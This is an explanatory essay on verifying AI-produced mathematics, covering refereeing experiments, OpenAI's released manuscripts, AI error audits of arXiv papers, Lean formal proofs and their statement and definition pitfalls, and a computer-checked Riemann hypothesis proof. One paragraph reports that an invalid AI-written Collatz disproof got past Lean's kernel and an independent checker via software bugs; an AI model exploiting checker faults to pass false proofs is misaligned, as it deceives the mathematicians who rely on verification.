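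In the first round, people had a week to work on the problems before the organizers released their solutions. The organizers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the results, as they explain in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). The round therefore produced no official count of sound and flawed solutions, and it can't show how often specialists accepted a wrong proof.

In the second round, the organizers tested four systems on ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams built the other three on publicly available models. A technical failure left 39 submissions instead of 40, and at least two specialists refereed each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission was "essentially flawless" or needed only minor revisions, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who had developed or led one of the four systems.

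That result counts the best of up to four attempts at each problem. A referee checking a single submission had a harder job. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for automatic checkers, leaving out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. The test has 16 proofs, and the referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them. These 16 are a selection, so 13 out of 16 isn't an error rate for the systems. Two or three referees may also have all missed an error, in which case the test counts a flawed proof as correct.

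In the third round, in October 2026, thirty specialists reviewed proofs by five systems without knowing which system had written each proof, which prevented a model's reputation from influencing them. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A single grade wouldn't show whether a referee had found an error or had given up on an obscure argument.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

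First Proof's referees each had to read a few proofs of statements that somebody had already proved. OpenAI gave mathematicians a much larger task on 6 October 2026, when it published a set of AI-written manuscripts. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 of them, in 372 problem families. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

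Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The results include a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules out zeros of an important function in part of the plane. The proof stunned leading mathematicians, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

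Some of the results came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" but gives no total. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report by The Verge, says OpenAI had formalized 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The 719 is probably the original 722 minus three that OpenAI withdrew.

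In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examines what the Lean code proves. He says that 290 of the theorems came with code, but that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Excluding those leaves about 250 results. One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

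The three withdrawn papers, none of which had Lean code, contained a sign error. Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs that needed repairs within the first four days, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The three withdrawals are less than 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. That figure is a poor estimate of how many are wrong, because it counts only errors that somebody had found, and few people could have read many of the manuscripts carefully by then. OpenAI also warned in its notes that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

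Specialists had trouble getting started on some of the papers. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, told The Verge that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. Buzzard said mathematicians could read work that might be wrong, wait for someone else to read it, or wait for a formal proof.

Some people wrote their own formal proofs. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several of these, including an independent Lean version of the quasi-Riemann argument and a more direct proof by the mathematician Alex Kontorovich. Others compared OpenAI's formal statements with the corresponding manuscripts. These projects let people check the results without following every line of OpenAI's prose.

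### Errors that authors miss

Mathematicians' own papers contain errors too. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a search for such errors. He and his colleagues took papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work without refereeing. They had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract each paper's main theorems and look for explicit counterexamples. A further stage verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

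| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear, but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

In the earlier group, 39 papers, or about one in 17, had a major error. The authors were presumably experts and had good reason to check their main theorems, but they still posted false ones. The search could find only false theorems. A true theorem with a wrong proof has no counterexample, so the share of papers with a seriously flawed proof may be higher. But any counterexamples that the verification stage wrongly accepted would make the figures too high.

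Only two papers in the later group had a major error, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The fall in major errors is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself, but the share of papers with no counterexample rose by 25 percentage points, which is far too much to be chance.

Gehrunger thinks a likely reason is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Colleagues had told him that they do this. Another possible reason is that AI wrote parts of the newer papers, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-written argument. More than a quarter of the arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged using AI. The newer papers are more reliable if authors had fixed their errors, but they may only look more reliable if the checker misses more errors in AI-written arguments. Having specialists recheck a sample from both groups would help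 distinguish the two explanations.

AI checks can make a specialist's work much easier even when the specialist has the final say. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five. One of the five was his own paper, in which a proof misdescribed certain objects, although the theorem still seemed to hold. His former student had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier.

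He points out that he can verify a specific objection, such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2", in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. This fits the earlier evidence from AI checkers that much of the difficulty is finding the error. But he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, so we can't calculate a detection rate from his sample.

### Letting a computer check every step

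Formal proof breaks checking into the smallest possible steps. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes, someone writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant tests each step against a few basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final decision. The steps it checks are so simple that checking them requires no knowledge of the subject.

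Checking by computer is especially valuable for long proofs, where a human reader's occasional false alarms add up. A proof assistant's kernel that works as designed never rejects a sound step or accepts a faulty one, however long the proof. It also catches many flaws that no single step reveals, such as a missing case, because it accepts a proof only when nothing remains to be proved.

The drawback of formalizing proofs used to be the amount of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic used AI to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, but a computer can check that its steps are valid.

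### How a correct proof can prove the wrong thing

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. The website of Lean has a simple definition that illustrates the problem. It calls a number n prime if it meets two conditions:

1. n is greater than 1.
2. No number k between 1 and n, excluding 1 and n themselves, divides n.

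The website then proves that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. Suppose someone leaves the first condition out of the definition of a prime. The number 1 now counts as prime, because there are no whole numbers strictly between 1 and 1. Since 1 divides every number, it is then a prime factor of every number, which proves the theorem. Lean would rightly accept this proof. The theorem's wording would be the same, but it would no longer establish anything about actual primes.

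Buzzard gives an example of a slip with the opposite effect, which makes a true statement false. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but any attempt to prove it will fail. Slips that make a statement false therefore tend to be noticed more often than slips that make it easier to prove.

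A statement can also become empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, one could prove anything about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a procedure for catching such problems. One model is instructed to translate the Lean statement back into literal English without repairing any mistakes, and another compares the translation with the original. In an earlier draft, the procedure caught a statement that had left out a change of scale between two sets of coordinates, which would have made one of its assumptions empty. It also caught a theorem that had lost one of its conditions.

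### What people still have to check

Someone who wants to rely on a formal proof has to check three things:

- The statement. Its assumptions and conclusion should match the theorem in the paper.
- The definitions. Every term in the statement should mean what mathematicians usually mean by it, and so should every term used to define those terms.
- The axioms. An author could add an unproved assumption, even the theorem itself, and derive the result from that. A Lean command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones.

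Definitions can take the most work to check. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains many definitions that experts have reviewed, but it doesn't cover all of mathematics. Buzzard reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the company Axiom's formal proof of it depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

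He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But a definition that includes too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is weaker evidence against that kind of mistake.

Even specialists who are looking for such mistakes miss them. The team behind *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) formalized 50 theorem statements from papers in a leading journal and reviewed them by hand. They then had AI models search for mistakes, and confirmed the findings themselves. The results were as follows:

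| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the formal statement | 11 |
| Missing assumption in the original paper, which made the theorem false as written | 7 |

The human reviewers had therefore missed mistakes in at least 22% of the formal statements, even though a statement is usually much shorter than a proof. The assumptions missing from the original papers were mostly trivial, like many of the edge cases in Gehrunger's study. Human readers fill in obvious assumptions without noticing, but in Lean they have to be stated.

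The problem also occurs in FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, which had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026. These affected up to 14% of the statements, since some may have needed several corrections.

### People writing formal proofs with AI help

Writing a formal proof takes different skills from reading an ordinary one. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven people six mathematical problems with ordinary proofs and asked them to formalize the statements and proofs in Lean. Each person worked on three problems with any AI tools they liked and three without. The experiment took place in mid-2025, before coding agents became popular, so the tools were much weaker than today's.

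AI tools raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 50). They had no clear effect on how long people took. All seven participants knew at least the basics of Lean, and most had done postgraduate mathematics, but there was one problem that nobody solved, even with AI.

Experienced Lean users graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Compiling the code wouldn't have been enough, since someone could prove a misstated theorem, or state the theorem correctly and fail to prove it. The combined score doesn't distinguish these two failures, which call for different skills. A computer can detect an unfinished proof, but recognizing a wrong statement requires understanding the theorem.

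Most participants used AI for small pieces of code or to find lemmas, and did much of the formalizing themselves. One participant, who had limited experience of both Lean and mathematics, left nearly everything to AI and solved only one of the six problems. We can't tell from one person's results whether inexperience, heavy reliance on AI or something else was the cause. But a beginner may be able to produce formal code with AI and not be able to tell whether it expresses the intended mathematics. Today's models can write far better proofs, but a beginner would still have trouble judging whether the formal statements are right.

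### Seventeen million lines

The largest test of this kind of checking came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a certain line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand, and it has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

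The next day, people who develop and use Lean certified that the proof was correct. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they explain how it met four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

| Test | How the proof met it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
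| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that the statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit his proof. This made the human part of the checking unusually easy. For the Hodge conjecture, someone would first have to check those 10,000 lines of definitions.

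Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors and that its main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checking program checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

### Whether people need to understand the proof

Two days after the release, Cornelißen wrote that nobody had yet understood the proof. Some critics doubt that a proof nobody understands is worth much. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing, simplifying and using it. A proof that nobody can read never goes through this process. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October release and object to computer-checked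 proofs on three grounds.

Their first objection is that a formal proof depends on having the right definitions. Their example is Euler's formula, which says that the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. Euler took for granted that the solid had no holes or internal cavities. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out a definition that excluded such cases.

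The errors in formal statements show that this is a real problem, but ordinary proofs have it too. Euler's readers also had to discover what his proof left unstated. Formalization at least makes someone write the definitions down. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that formal checkers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. That prediction was wrong for the four-color theorem, whose proof was formally checked in Coq in 2005.

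They also ask how the checker itself is checked. Lean's kernel is software, and in the summer of 2026 researchers and AI agents found bugs in it. DeMillo and Lipton describe an invalid AI-written disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that both the kernel and an independent checker accepted. Lean's developers responded by adding a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). That proof still relies on the official kernel to check it and on the assumption that standard set theory is consistent. A second version of the new checker, written in a different programming language, guards against faults in the software that runs the first. To get past all the checkers, a false proof would have to exploit faults in several separate programs.

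A kernel checks a finished Lean proof in the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a model or a random process, so readers don't have to trust the source. DeMillo and Lipton are mistaken when they also say that accepting a Lean proof means trusting the model that wrote it.

Their third objection is the strongest, because it applies even when the proof is perfect. They argue that mathematicians value proofs mainly for ideas they can use elsewhere, and that a student can't learn anything from an unreadable one. A computer check gives only "verified" or "not verified". DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to pick one important result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and answer questions from the audience. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) interprets the 1979 argument in a similar way. In that interpretation, the part that survives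 is the claim that readers make mathematics trustworthy, even if mechanical checking works.

Correctness and understanding are separate goals, and a computer can help with the first without achieving the second. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues that if mathematicians spend less effort checking proofs line by line, they can spend more on deciding whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. Knowing only that a statement is true can also be useful. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of it would remove that condition even before anyone understood why the hypothesis holds. DeMillo and Lipton respond that nobody systematically goes through the literature removing such conditions, but people who use those theorems could still rely on them with more confidence. The Lean and Mathlib communities seem to agree that work remains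 after verification, since they write in their statement that they look forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. The two can follow different arguments, and the written one can contain an error even if the formal one is sound. Mathematicians who accepted the flawed written proof because of the Lean code would then believe a true theorem for the wrong reason. Someone who wants to learn from the written proof therefore still has to check its steps.
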